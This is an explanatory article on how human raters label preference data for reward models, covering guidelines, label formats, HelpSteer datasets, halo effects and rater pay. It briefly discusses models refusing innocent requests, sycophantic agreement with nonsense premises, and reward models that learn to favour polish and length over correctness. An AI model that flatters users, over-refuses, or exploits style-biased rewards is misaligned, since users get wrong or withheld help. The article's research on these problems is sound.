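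OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first when labeling data to train the reward model, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the resulting policy. Anyone who mistakes the published evaluation instructions for the training instructions will get the order backwards. Ouyang and colleagues were looking into putting truthfulness and harmlessness first during training too, but worried that a model might then learn to refuse innocent requests.

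Wang and colleagues told raters to weigh errors by their impact instead of counting them. For example, a user might ask who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while another names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the first answer even though it has more errors, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner. They should also generally prefer an answer that addresses a false premise in the question.

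The same guidelines are less consistent about formatting. They rank clarity and formatting below correctness, yet they let a rater mark an answer "much better" for a major difference in readability and formatting, the same mark the rater would give if the other answer contained a major mistake. This does no harm if both answers are correct, but a rater who overlooks a mistake will think they are and may record a strong preference for the better-looking one.

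### Fact checks and worked examples

Telling raters to put accuracy first has no effect unless they notice inaccuracies, so some developers also tell them to check. In its expanded instructions, Anthropic asked raters to fact-check specific claims and to view web links with "great suspicion", because the model had no internet access and often made addresses up. Raters still often preferred answers with dead links, which they could have found by clicking them. Anthropic hadn't expected raters to do much fact-checking, despite asking for it.

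Worked examples can show raters faults they might not recognise from a definition. Another model reply to the dog and cat question states that 70% of pet owners with several animals have problems, and recommends feeding them side by side. Anthropic told raters that the statistic was made up and the advice wrong. Raters can learn from this example to distrust precise percentages in later answers, which they might not have learned from the word "honest" alone.

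Partway through the project, Anthropic also suggested to its regular workers, a group of around 30 people, that they ask the model nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. It said the model should learn to contradict them. This is close to an instruction to penalise sycophancy, but it came in a list of suggestions about harmlessness, where workers were trying to trick the model into behaving badly, so they may not have applied it when they asked for ordinary help.

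### The business plan under two guidelines

The numbers in this example are invented. Under a vague guideline, raters must choose the more helpful and honest answer to the user with the business plan. As in the earlier example, 20 of 100 raters do the sum and choose B, and 60 of the 80 who skim choose A. A rater could follow the guideline in good faith and still choose A, because A contains no false statement about the revenue, though it doesn't correct the user's error.

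A more specific guideline might tell raters to recalculate any figure that the advice depends on and to prefer an answer that corrects the user's mistake. If a share x of raters do the calculation and choose B, and three-quarters of the rest still choose A, then:

A's share of the labels = 0.75 × (1 - x)

When x, the share of raters who check, is 20%, A gets 60% of the labels. The two answers tie when a third of raters check, and A gets only 30% when 60% check. At that point the labels imply a gap of 0.85 in B's favour, compared with 0.41 in A's favour under the vague guideline. The instruction can therefore reverse the result even if many raters ignore it.

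A guideline can also name features to ignore, such as compliments and headings. Suppose still only 20 raters check the sum, but the other 80 disregard style and split evenly. B then wins by 60 labels to 40, although no additional rater has found the error. This depends on raters being able to ignore what they like, and the halo effect that Hosking and colleagues found suggests that they often can't. If the instruction removes only half of the skimmers' lean towards A, 62.5% of them still choose it and the result is a tie.

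Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, a rater who does the calculation should prefer B. Without it, the rater may think both answers are correct, move down the list to formatting, and mark A as better, or even much better. The pair might also never get a label, because NVIDIA told raters to skip requests for financial advice. A dataset built this way would contain few examples of a model correcting a user about their finances, however well the raters worked.

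### Testing different instructions on the same items

To measure how much a guideline matters, a researcher would give the same pairs to two similar groups of raters, change only the instructions, and compare the labels. The datasets described above don't provide this comparison. For instance, OpenAI changed the order of priorities it gave raters between training and final evaluation, but by then the raters were judging different answers. Other studies come closer, though each differs from this test in an important way.

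*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, relabelled a set of human-verified pairs by several procedures and measured how often each reproduced the original human label, separately for objective and subjective pairs.

| Procedure | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language model with human curation | 87% | 77% |
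| The same, with retrieved examples suited to each pair | 93% | 84% |

The first two procedures differ by six points on objective pairs but only one on subjective pairs. This fits the idea that help with checking matters most when answers can be checked. But the procedures also differ in who gives the label, and none of them tests the wording of an instruction. Agreement with the original labels also doesn't prove that a label is right.

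*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) tested the effect of instructions by having language models annotate several datasets with either a minimal task description or the full guidelines that people had used. The full guidelines substantially improved performance on every dataset and with every model. However, the labellers were language models, and they weren't choosing between two chat answers. The result shows that the guidelines contained useful information, but human raters, who can get bored reading a long document, might have used less of it.

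Wang and colleagues offer indirect evidence about human raters. They told raters of coding answers to check whether the code had enough comments. Of the explanations those raters wrote for their choices, 38.0% mentioned length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction, but it could also come from the coding answers being about a fifth longer on average, or from the raters' experience in software engineering.

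There are good reasons to expect instructions to change preference labels, but these comparisons don't show by how much. A developer can test this cheaply, since a few hundred pairs and two versions of the guideline would reveal a large effect.

### Recovering the rules that raters followed

A developer can also work backwards from the labels. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this, and looked for the list of principles that would best reproduce labels that already exist:

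maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over all constitutions c with at most n principles

Here p_o stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels a language model M gives when following c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match.

The method first shows a language model one labelled pair at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". This gives a long list with many near-duplicates, so the researchers group similar principles and keep one at random from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs and records which answer, if either, the principle favours. The researchers discard principles that don't help reproduce the labels or are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. They rank the rest by the number of labels each gets right minus the number it gets wrong, and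 keep the top n.

Testing the principles against the labels guards against made-up explanations like those Prolific got from a model. Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on small artificial datasets built from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs or lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often closely matched the rules.

They then used 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. On the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one, presumably because its own preferences already resembled the raters'. High agreement on such data is therefore weak evidence that raters followed the recovered principles. The researchers also swapped every label, so GPT-4o had to go against its own preferences. With 65 pairs to learn from and 65 new pairs to test on, it matched 66% of the swapped labels with a constitution and 27% without one. With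 324 pairs for each, the figures were 61% and 34%. The principles clearly carried information about the labels, but even with a constitution GPT-4o got more than a third of them wrong.

A developer could check whether raters apply a written guideline by giving the same model first the guideline and then the recovered principles, and comparing how many labels it reproduces with each. If it reproduces more with the recovered principles, the raters may be following unwritten rules. In NVIDIA's case, a principle favouring longer answers would be a warning sign, because raters were supposed to ignore length in most cases. There is some reason to check for one, since 31.2% of the raters' explanations across the whole dataset mention length or detail, although this count includes words such as "thorough", which may only be praise for a complete answer.

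A missing principle is harder to interpret. Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy" compression of the labels, and different constitutions may fit the same labels equally well. "Prefer headings" and "prefer clear organisation" could predict many of the same choices, so a constitution that includes only the second doesn't show that raters ignored headings.

The 10% cut-off can also remove the most important principle. In another invented example, there are 1,000 labelled pairs. A principle that favours headings is relevant to 400 of them and matches the raters' labels on 220 and contradicts them on 180, for a net score of 40. A principle that favours correcting the user's mistakes is relevant to only 50 pairs but matches the labels on 48, for a net score of 46. The method keeps the headings principle and discards the better one, because the better one applies to only 5% of pairs.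 A developer who then concluded that raters don't reward corrections would be wrong. For important but rare rules, it is better to collect pairs where the rule applies and test it on those.

### The dispute over long guidelines

Anthropic said it kept instructions open because it expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to put into rules. It also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking. Writing long guidelines and paying raters to read and apply them takes money that a developer could spend on more comparisons.

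Using many raters helps only if their mistakes tend to cancel out. If most people who skim prefer the answer with headings, collecting more labels measures that preference more precisely but doesn't help the developer find out which answer is useful. HH-RLHF also relied heavily on a few raters. When Anthropic chose its regular workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Some of that disagreement may be the variety Anthropic wanted, but some must come from raters missing things.

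Critics of long guidelines can also point out that raters skip them, but this is mainly an argument about where to put instructions. In HH-RLHF, the warning about dead links was on a linked page, and many raters either didn't read it or didn't act on it. Ouyang and colleagues placed yes-or-no questions beside each answer, including whether it gave harmful advice, so raters saw the criterion while judging. The business plan task could likewise include a box for whether the user's figures add up. Raters would probably catch more errors with a short guideline and that box than with a ten-page guideline that lacked it.

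The objection about taste is harder to answer, because a detailed guideline lets a few people at a company decide what millions of users will get. NVIDIA told raters to assume that users are fluent in English, and to deduct fewer points for answering a Chinese question in English than for answering it in Japanese. That may suit many users, but not someone who wrote in Chinese because they can't read English. Similarly, a rule that rewards code comments doesn't help a programmer who wants code without them.

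Open-ended instructions don't remove this influence. Anthropic chose its regular workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and those workers' unwritten tastes then shaped the data. Outsiders can criticise NVIDIA's assumption about English because NVIDIA published it, but they would find it much harder to spot a similar assumption held by 20 workers.

Developers can also vary the level of detail in their guidelines, giving strict instructions about matters of fact and leaving more room on tone. For the business plan, they could require every rater to work out 200 × $30 × 12 but let raters decide how kindly the model should break the news.

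## Label formats: comparisons, scales, attributes and rubrics

If a form offers only a choice between A and B, it doesn't record the rater's reason. A rater who chooses B after working out that 200 × $30 × 12 makes $72,000 gives the same label as one who simply liked the shorter answer. Other formats keep more of the rater's judgement, but surface features can influence the labels in all of them.

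### Choices, strength and ties

A forced choice records only which answer the rater preferred. Anything that shapes the rater's overall impression can affect that choice, including the order of the text. Lambert's *Preference Data* warns of prefix bias, where the opening of an answer has too much influence on the choice. This bias would help answer A, which opens with thanks. The order of the two answers may matter as well. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or raters may have favoured the answer they read last.

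Raters can also record how strong a preference is. In HelpSteer2-Preference they marked the better answer as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), and Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training a reward model on these marks. Here d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, m is the mark and σ is the logistic function:

Regular loss = −ln σ(d)

Margin loss = −ln σ(d − m)

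Scaled loss = −m × ln σ(d)

The regular loss doesn't use the mark for how much better one answer is. The margin loss requires a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the mark is higher, and the scaled loss gives a "much better" label three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the models trained with the regular and margin losses both reached 91.5%, and the one trained with the scaled loss reached 92.7%.

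Strength marks can change the winner in the business-plan case. Suppose the 20 raters who did the sum mark B as much better, while the other 80 record slight preferences, 60 for A and 20 for B. Under the scaled loss, A's labels have a total weight of 60 and B's have 80 (20 × 3 + 20). The best-fitting gap is then ln(80/60), or 0.29 in B's favour, whereas the choices alone gave 0.41 in A's favour. Strength marks help only if the raters who find the error also mark stronger preferences, because a rater who skims and marks A as much better for its headings also gets triple weight.

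How strongly raters mark a preference may also depend on habit. In HelpSteer3, raters from the vendor Scale AI mostly marked one answer as "better", while multilingual raters from another vendor, Translated, more often gave marks that averaged near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to judge more strongly, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, were easier. Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose marks clustered near zero, and the HelpSteer3 coding prompts came from the same older collection but received strong marks. Whatever the cause, a developer who mixes such groups under the scaled loss gives more weight to the group that marks more strongly.

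For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA gave raters no tie option because it wanted them to look harder for differences instead of staying neutral. When it averaged their scores, 22% of pairs still came out at zero, and NVIDIA left those pairs out of training. If two answers are equally useful, a rater who must choose can only go by surface features. A tie option avoids that false preference, but the ties may still not be used to train the reward model, since the standard pairwise loss doesn't use them.

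Raters could also mark "neither response is valid" when both answers were too poor to compare. In HelpSteer3, NVIDIA removed any pair that received even one such mark. If both answers to the business plan had missed the error, a careful rater might have chosen this option, and the dataset would have contained no record of the problem.

Unlike a tie, a "cannot judge" label means the rater lacked the knowledge or time to compare the answers. HelpSteer2-Preference raters could skip tasks they felt unable to rate. This option helps with visibly hard questions, such as one about tax law, but it helps less with the business plan, because a rater who skims doesn't realize there was anything to check.

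### Scoring one answer at a time

With absolute scores, raters give each answer a number, usually from one to five or one to seven. A thumbs up or down is the simplest version. Unlike a choice between two answers, scores can show that both were bad. A reward model trained on scores from zero to four tends to give scores in that range, so a developer can set a minimum acceptable score. Scores from NVIDIA's best comparison-trained model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt.

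Scores are coarser than comparisons because a rater may give two answers the same score and still prefer one. In 45.5% of HelpSteer2-Preference pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters showed a consistent preference.

Scores and choices can also contradict each other. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for answers from Alpaca-7B, an early and fairly weak chat model. They compared the choice implied by each pair of scores with the choice raters made when they saw the answers together. The two differed in 58% of 500 human comparisons, and in 59.4% of comparisons when GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both kinds of label.

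Those figures overstate the conflict. Bansal and colleagues counted a tie against a preference as a disagreement, and their human raters gave so many answers the top score of seven that ties must have been common. The raters also disagreed with one another. A fourth rater matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when one verdict was a tie and the other a preference. Still, 58% disagreement is poor, because two labels picked at random from three equally likely options would differ 67% of the time.

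Raters gave denser text higher scores when they scored answers one at a time, but they preferred the more accurate answer when they compared two of the same answers, probably because the second answer gave them something to check against. A rater who sees only answer A has no hint that its revenue figure is wrong, while one who also reads answer B learns that the figure should be $72,000 and can confirm this in a few seconds. Single scores may therefore reward density and polish more than comparisons do, at least when one of the two answers is right.

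The choice of format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of several Alpaca answers. When people compared the results with a reference answer, the choice-trained system improved on plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained system by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the choice-trained system improved by 4 points and the score-trained system by 5. A team that trains and tests with the same format may mistake a better fit to that format for a better model.

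The two label formats conflict far less in NVIDIA's data. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But the same people scored each answer just before choosing between them, and most people try to be consistent with what they just wrote. Bansal and colleagues collected the two kinds of label independently, so their study is a stricter test of whether the formats agree.

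Wang and colleagues compared the formats on the same HelpSteer2 answers and found little difference once they had chosen the best training method for each. The model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0% on RewardBench, and the one trained on choices that also recorded the strength of the preference reached 92.7%. A model trained first on the scores and then on the choices reached 93.7%, which suggests that each format holds some information the other lacks. These differences are small, and NVIDIA, which made HelpSteer2, stopped using RewardBench for its next dataset, partly because of flaws in the benchmark. For example, right and wrong answers to its maths problems were formatted differently, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking the maths.

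### The HelpSteer datasets

The HelpSteer series includes the largest recent public collections of human preference data, according to Lambert, and its developer changed the label format over time. In the first HelpSteer, in 2023, one rater scored each answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three raters per answer and added two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. It also cut the answers per prompt from four to two, to make the work less tiring, and had raters score both in a row.

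| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater enters | Five scores per answer | Choice with strength, plus reasons | Choice with strength, plus a reason of one or two sentences |
| Pairs | 10,681 | 9,125 | 40,476 |
| Raters per item | 3.41 on average | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Final agreement (kappa) | 0.79 for helpfulness | 0.88 | 0.89 |

HelpSteer2's raters gave each response separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues included verbosity so that a reward model could learn to distinguish length from quality. If raters only say which answer is better, and longer answers are better on average, the model may learn to reward length itself.

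In all three datasets, NVIDIA removed outliers by keeping only the three labels for each item that agreed most with one another. It discarded the item if those three still differed by more than two points. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA and Scale AI threw out about half of the annotations they collected, including those from raters they no longer trusted.

The kappa in the table measures agreement, where zero means no better than chance and one means perfect. This version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In HelpSteer2-Preference it was 0.49 for the raw labels, 0.84 after outlier removal and 0.88 after NVIDIA also dropped the pairs that averaged zero. That rise came entirely from removing data, not from raters judging answers better. In HelpSteer2, better judging may explain some of the rise, because NVIDIA also clarified the guidelines for awkward cases during the project.

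Outlier removal works when most raters are careful, but it can discard a correct label when most make the same mistake. With five raters in the same proportions as the earlier hundred, three skimmers mark A as slightly better, a fourth rater marks B as slightly better, and the fifth does the calculation and marks B as much better. The filter keeps the three labels that agree most, all for A, so the final label is "A slightly better". An average of all five would lean slightly towards B but round to zero, so the pair would drop out of training.

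Llama 3 70B reward models scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on the filtered HelpSteer2 data, compared with 73.9% for HH-RLHF and 66.1% for the first HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues attribute HelpSteer2's higher result to data quality and to the detail in the five scores given to each answer. The prompts and the models that wrote the answers had also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra raters or the filtering contributed.

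HelpSteer3 shows that labels with high rater agreement can still train a reward model to favor style. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. The longer or better formatted answer is the right one on easy items and the wrong one on hard items. A reward model trained on the English data scored 92.1% on the easy items and 71.1% on the hard ones, while one trained on the multilingual data scored 86.5% and 80.0%. The English model picked the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

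Both sets of raters used the same format, so it can't explain the difference. Answer length is a better clue. Preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones in the three English subsets and 4% longer in the multilingual one, although NVIDIA had told raters to disregard length in most cases. But a longer answer often does contain more of what the user needs, and a reward model trained on one overall preference can't distinguish completeness from padding.

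### Separate scores and the halo effect

Separate scores for accuracy, clarity and tone ought to solve this problem, but only if the rater judges each one separately. Under the halo effect, one overall impression influences every score, so the scores all record the same opinion. A rater who likes answer A may give it full marks for accuracy without checking anything, because a polished answer feels like the work of someone who got the facts right.

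In HelpSteer2, correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.94, so the two scores shared about 89% of their variance. Wang and colleagues argue that the answers in the dataset were better, with nearly all of them coherent, so factual accuracy determined how helpful they were. That is plausible, but a halo effect would produce the same correlation, and so would raters who skipped the fact check and gave both attributes the same score. The same doubt applies to HUMAINE, where a single factor explained most of the variation across five ratings.

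By contrast, verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, down from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer, so raters could evidently describe an answer as wordy without letting that affect their view of its quality. Unlike a correctness rating, a verbosity rating describes the answer rather than judging it, so raters have less reason to adjust it to suit their overall opinion. Developers may therefore get more from asking raters what an answer contains than from asking them to grade more qualities.

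High correlations alone can't show whether there is a halo effect. A better test is to change one thing at a time. For example, a researcher could add a false figure to an answer without changing its style and see whether clarity scores fall, or add headings to a wrong answer and see whether accuracy scores rise. In the assertiveness experiment by Hosking and colleagues, which came close to this test, raters noticed fewer errors in answers that sounded assertive.

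Developers who collect attribute scores have to decide how to combine them. Wang and colleagues got a slightly better reward model from the helpfulness score alone (93.0%) than from all five attributes (92.4%). They point out that a single score avoids conflicts between attributes and the need to choose weights. Separate scores are still useful for auditing, because a developer can check directly whether raters rewarded long answers.

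### Reasons and feature-level questions

A written reason can record information that no scale can. A rater who prefers B might write that it corrects the revenue to $72,000. That sentence may be the only evidence in the dataset that the plan contains an error, and it would let a developer distinguish the raters who checked from those who skimmed.

Training reward models on raters' written reasons has so far worked poorly. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2-Preference to train models to read two answers, write a reason and name a winner. These models reached 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for a version that named the winner without giving a reason. Models that scored each answer separately did better than both. The dataset had only about 6,600 training items with free-form reasons, so more structured reasons might work better. Written reasons also include only what raters choose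 to mention, and few raters will write that they picked an answer for its headings.

Feature-level questions are a more structured alternative. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two mushrooms they would rather pick and then which colour, shape or weight they preferred. The reward model learns from both kinds of answer:

total loss = (1 − w) × loss on whole items + w × loss on features

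Here w, between zero and one, sets how much the feature questions count. The method assumes that an item's value is the sum of its features' values.

Peng and colleagues asked people to choose between two options and name the features that mattered to their choice, then treated any feature they left out as irrelevant. If someone chose a mushroom for its colour and didn't mention weight, the researchers created a new pair with the two weights swapped and kept the same winner. In mushroom picking and flight booking tasks, this method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than training on the choices alone. In a user study, the extra questions did not significantly increase participants' effort.

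For chat models, the swap could separate content from style. If a rater chose B for its arithmetic, a developer could move A's headings to B and keep the label, so the reward model would learn that headings hadn't decided the choice. But the parts of an answer are harder to separate than the colour and weight of a mushroom. Headings help in a correct answer but may do harm in a wrong one by making it look more reliable, so scoring each feature separately and adding the scores would misjudge their value. Rewriting an answer in another style can also change its content. And if a rater skimmed the answers, chose A and mentioned only its "clear advice", the swap would produce more labels in favour of an answer that misses the error.

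### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric replaces broad qualities with specific criteria, which a rater marks one by one, often as yes or no. HelpSteer3 raters had 12 checkboxes of this kind for each answer, in addition to their five scores. For example, they could mark under correctness that an answer lacked key information or contained an unwarranted refusal, and under coherence that it repeated itself.

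One box, "Should have addressed a false premise, mistake, or ambiguity in the prompt", fits answer A almost exactly. But NVIDIA placed it under coherence, which counts for less than correctness in its ranking rules, and told raters to tick it only if the omission made the answer confusing or misleading. A rater could follow these instructions and still give A full marks for correctness. Wang and colleagues also trained the reward models on the overall preference, not directly on the boxes.

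A computer program can check some criteria. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letters, and the poem's charm or formatting won't affect the result. But the program will also pass a dull poem, so the developer still needs someone to judge its quality.

Language models can apply broader criteria. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to critique each answer before scoring it, using written criteria such as accuracy, relevance, clarity and the right amount of detail. The table compares how much the scores of these models and of ordinary reward models dropped between the easy and hard items of RM-Bench. A smaller drop means style had less influence.

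| Training data | Ordinary reward model | Model that critiques against written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 26.5 points | 20.8 points |
| HelpSteer3, English | 21.0 points | 18.4 points |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 6.5 points | 15.6 points |

The critiques reduced the influence of style in two cases and increased it in the third. They helped more consistently with maths, where accuracy rose from between 74% and 85% to above 91% with all three datasets. The criteria don't explain all of this gain, because the critiquing models started from a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. When Wang and colleagues started from an ordinary Llama model, accuracy on the hard items was only 57.6%. A criterion about accuracy does little good unless the model can check the answer, and criteria such as clarity and detail can lead the model to reward style again.

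The coding part of HelpSteer3 shows how a rating criterion can lead a reward model to favor style. NVIDIA asked the raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 94.0% on the easy items of RM-Bench and 52.2% on the hard ones, where random guessing would score 50%. Good comments help programmers maintain code, so the raters had reason to reward them. But the model apparently learned to reward presentation so strongly that it could barely identify the correct answer when the wrong one was more polished.

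Rubrics also omit whatever their authors didn't think of. A general rubric for business advice might include realistic costs, a marketing plan and next steps, and answer A could satisfy every item. Only an author who had looked closely at this particular plan would add an item about the revenue.

### The business plan in three formats

In this invented example, the same 100 raters judge the pair by choice, by attribute and by rubric. Their choices are the same as before. For the attributes, they score accuracy, clarity and tone from one to five. The 20 who do the sum give A a one for accuracy and B a five, while the 80 who skim give both a four, so average accuracy is 3.4 for A and 4.2 for B. All 100 raters give A a five for both clarity and tone, and give B a four for clarity and a three for tone.

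The rubric has five items, worth one point each. B gets the points for correcting the revenue to $72,000 and for warning that the plan loses money. A gets the points for suggesting next steps, using headings and acknowledging the user's effort.

| Format and scoring rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, one vote each | 60 | 40 | A |
| Choice, weighted by strength | 60 | 80 | B |
| Attributes, equal weights | 13.4 | 11.2 | A |
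| Attributes, accuracy counted five times | 27 | 28 | B |
| Rubric, one point per item | 3 | 2 | A |
| Rubric, B's two items counted double | 3 | 4 | B |

In every format, the winner depends on how the developer weights the entries. With attributes, B wins only if accuracy counts at least 3.75 times as much as each of the others. A small halo effect would rule that out. If the skimmers gave A five for accuracy instead of four because it looks professional, both answers would average 4.2 for accuracy, and giving accuracy more weight could not put B ahead.

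This problem affects the rubric less because its author has already done the calculation. A rater who skims can still look for "$72,000" in each answer, and so can a language model or a simple text search. If the rubric item leaves out the number and raters have to judge whether the figures are correct, each rater must do the calculation, and in this example 80 of the 100 don't.

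## Raters' expertise, pay and quality checks

The 80 raters who skip the sum may be hardworking and good at arithmetic. Many raters earn a fixed amount per item or work to a time limit, so checking an answer can cost them money. Judging an answer by its length, headings and tone takes no extra time, because they notice these while reading.

Paying raters per comparison can reward skimming. In a hypothetical case where a developer pays $1.50 per comparison, a rater who skims takes three minutes and earns $30 an hour, while one who checks the facts takes ten minutes and earns $9. Skimming would still pay more than twice as well if the developer refused to pay for wrong labels. If skimmers were right 70% of the time and checkers 90%, skimmers would earn $21 an hour and checkers $8.10. A real penalty would probably be weaker, since no developer can recheck every label. Checking pays better only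 if a mistake can cost the rater much more than the payment for one comparison, for example through a lost bonus or lost future work.

An hourly wage removes the reward for speed, but a time limit brings it back.

### Working conditions in 2025 and 2026

Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reprints a Guardian investigation of the people who rate answers from Google's Gemini models. One rater's limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. If a task has two responses and she reads 250 words a minute, reading takes four minutes. She then has 11 minutes to fact-check and rate the responses instead of 26, which is less than half the time she had before.

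In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert says the client on her project sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Under that rule, a rater who spends one more minute checking a suspicious figure can lose the pay for the whole task.

The trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and their median paid week was 29 hours. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Two-thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. A worker on the median wage and hours who waits three hours unpaid effectively earns about $13.60 an hour, and has a reason to rush when work arrives. Both organisations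 campaign for better conditions, and their respondents do many kinds of data work, so the figures may not hold for preference raters.

Specialists can earn far more than generalists. Mercor, which recruits raters for AI developers, told CBS News that its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*). It offers generalists $50 and some psychiatry experts up to $350. Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour to doctors in the US and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Advertised rates aren't the same as earnings, however. The Nation (2025) reported that subcontractors on Google products made about two-thirds of their co-workers' wages after staffing agencies took a cut.

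The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and nearly all reported growing demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae. A designer who labelled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until her project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

These accounts show that many raters have a reason to skim, but none of them compares labels made under different time limits. To measure the effect, a developer could give two similar groups of raters the same pairs of answers, allow one group 15 minutes per task and the other 30, and compare how often each group chooses a polished answer that contains an error.

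### Expert and lay raters

More time helps only if the rater knows what to look for. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 87% of workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. One remedy is to let raters skip such tasks, as in an instruction quoted by Android Authority that told Gemini raters to skip a prompt if they lacked the "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. But raters paid per task earn nothing for reading a prompt they then skip, so those who lack the expertise have a reason to guess.

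The other remedy is to hire experts. Two of the studies described earlier give some idea of how much a better-informed rater might notice. Hosking and colleagues reported factual errors in almost five times as many ordinary answers as their crowd did, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on fewer than two-thirds of comparisons. Neither result isolates the effect of expertise, because the researchers may also have spent longer on each answer. To separate the two, a study would need to have specialists and laypeople judge the same specialist answers under the same time limits.

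Experts are good value when they can spot an error that others would have to research. At the rates above, five minutes with a doctor at $180 an hour costs as much as an hour with a $15 rater. If the doctor sees within five minutes that a dose is dangerous, and the lay rater would need more than an hour to find out, the doctor is cheaper. For the business plan, however, anyone can multiply 200 by 30 by 12, so paying twelve times as much for an accountant would be a waste if the cheaper rater had time to do it.

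An expert on a tight deadline still has an incentive to skim. Experts also know things that users don't, which makes them less suited to judging whether an explanation is clear to a beginner. A lay rater whose only understanding of the subject comes from reading the answer may judge this better.

### Paying for care the developer can't see

A developer sees the label but not how carefully the rater made it. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent for effort the principal can't observe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to preference labels in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In their model, a rater labels a share η of items carefully and the rest at random. The developer offers a contract, and the rater then chooses the η that best balances expected pay against effort.

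The developer can estimate η in two ways. An expert can label some of the same items, or the rater can label some items twice without being told. Either way, the developer records how often the two labels match:

P(match) = (1 + cη)/2

The number c determines how informative the check is. For checks against an expert, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the probability that a careful rater picks answer A and q is the probability that the expert does. For checks that repeat items, c is 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the probability that a careful rater gives a different label the second time. The table applies the formula to simple cases, assuming that careful raters and experts split in the same proportions. The value δ = 0.02 comes from Liu and colleagues' simulations.

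| Check | c | Match rate if always careful | If careful 80% of the time | If never careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, pairs that split 60 to 40 | 0.04 | 52.0% | 51.6% | 50% |
| Expert, pairs that split 90 to 10 | 0.64 | 82.0% | 75.6% | 50% |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.02 | 0.98 | 99.0% | 89.2% | 50% |

On close pairs, a careful rater matches the expert hardly more often than chance, because careful people disagree too. The rater's own earlier label is a much better point of comparison. Liu and colleagues used the preference probabilities in four real datasets to estimate how many items an expert would need to check. For three of the datasets, reducing error rates to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 items per rater. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the developer reviews them weekly, an expert would have to check 10% to 50% of the labels. A developer who could afford that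 many expert checks could have the experts label the data instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

Once it has a match rate, the developer must turn it into pay. Under a binary contract, the rater gets a base payment plus a bonus if the match rate reaches a threshold. Under a linear contract, pay rises with each match. Liu and colleagues compared both with an ideal case in which the developer can observe η directly, and worked out how the developer's loss relative to that ideal shrinks as the number of checked items, n, grows:

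Binary contract: loss ∝ 1/√(I × n × ln n)

Linear contract: loss ∝ 1/(I × n)

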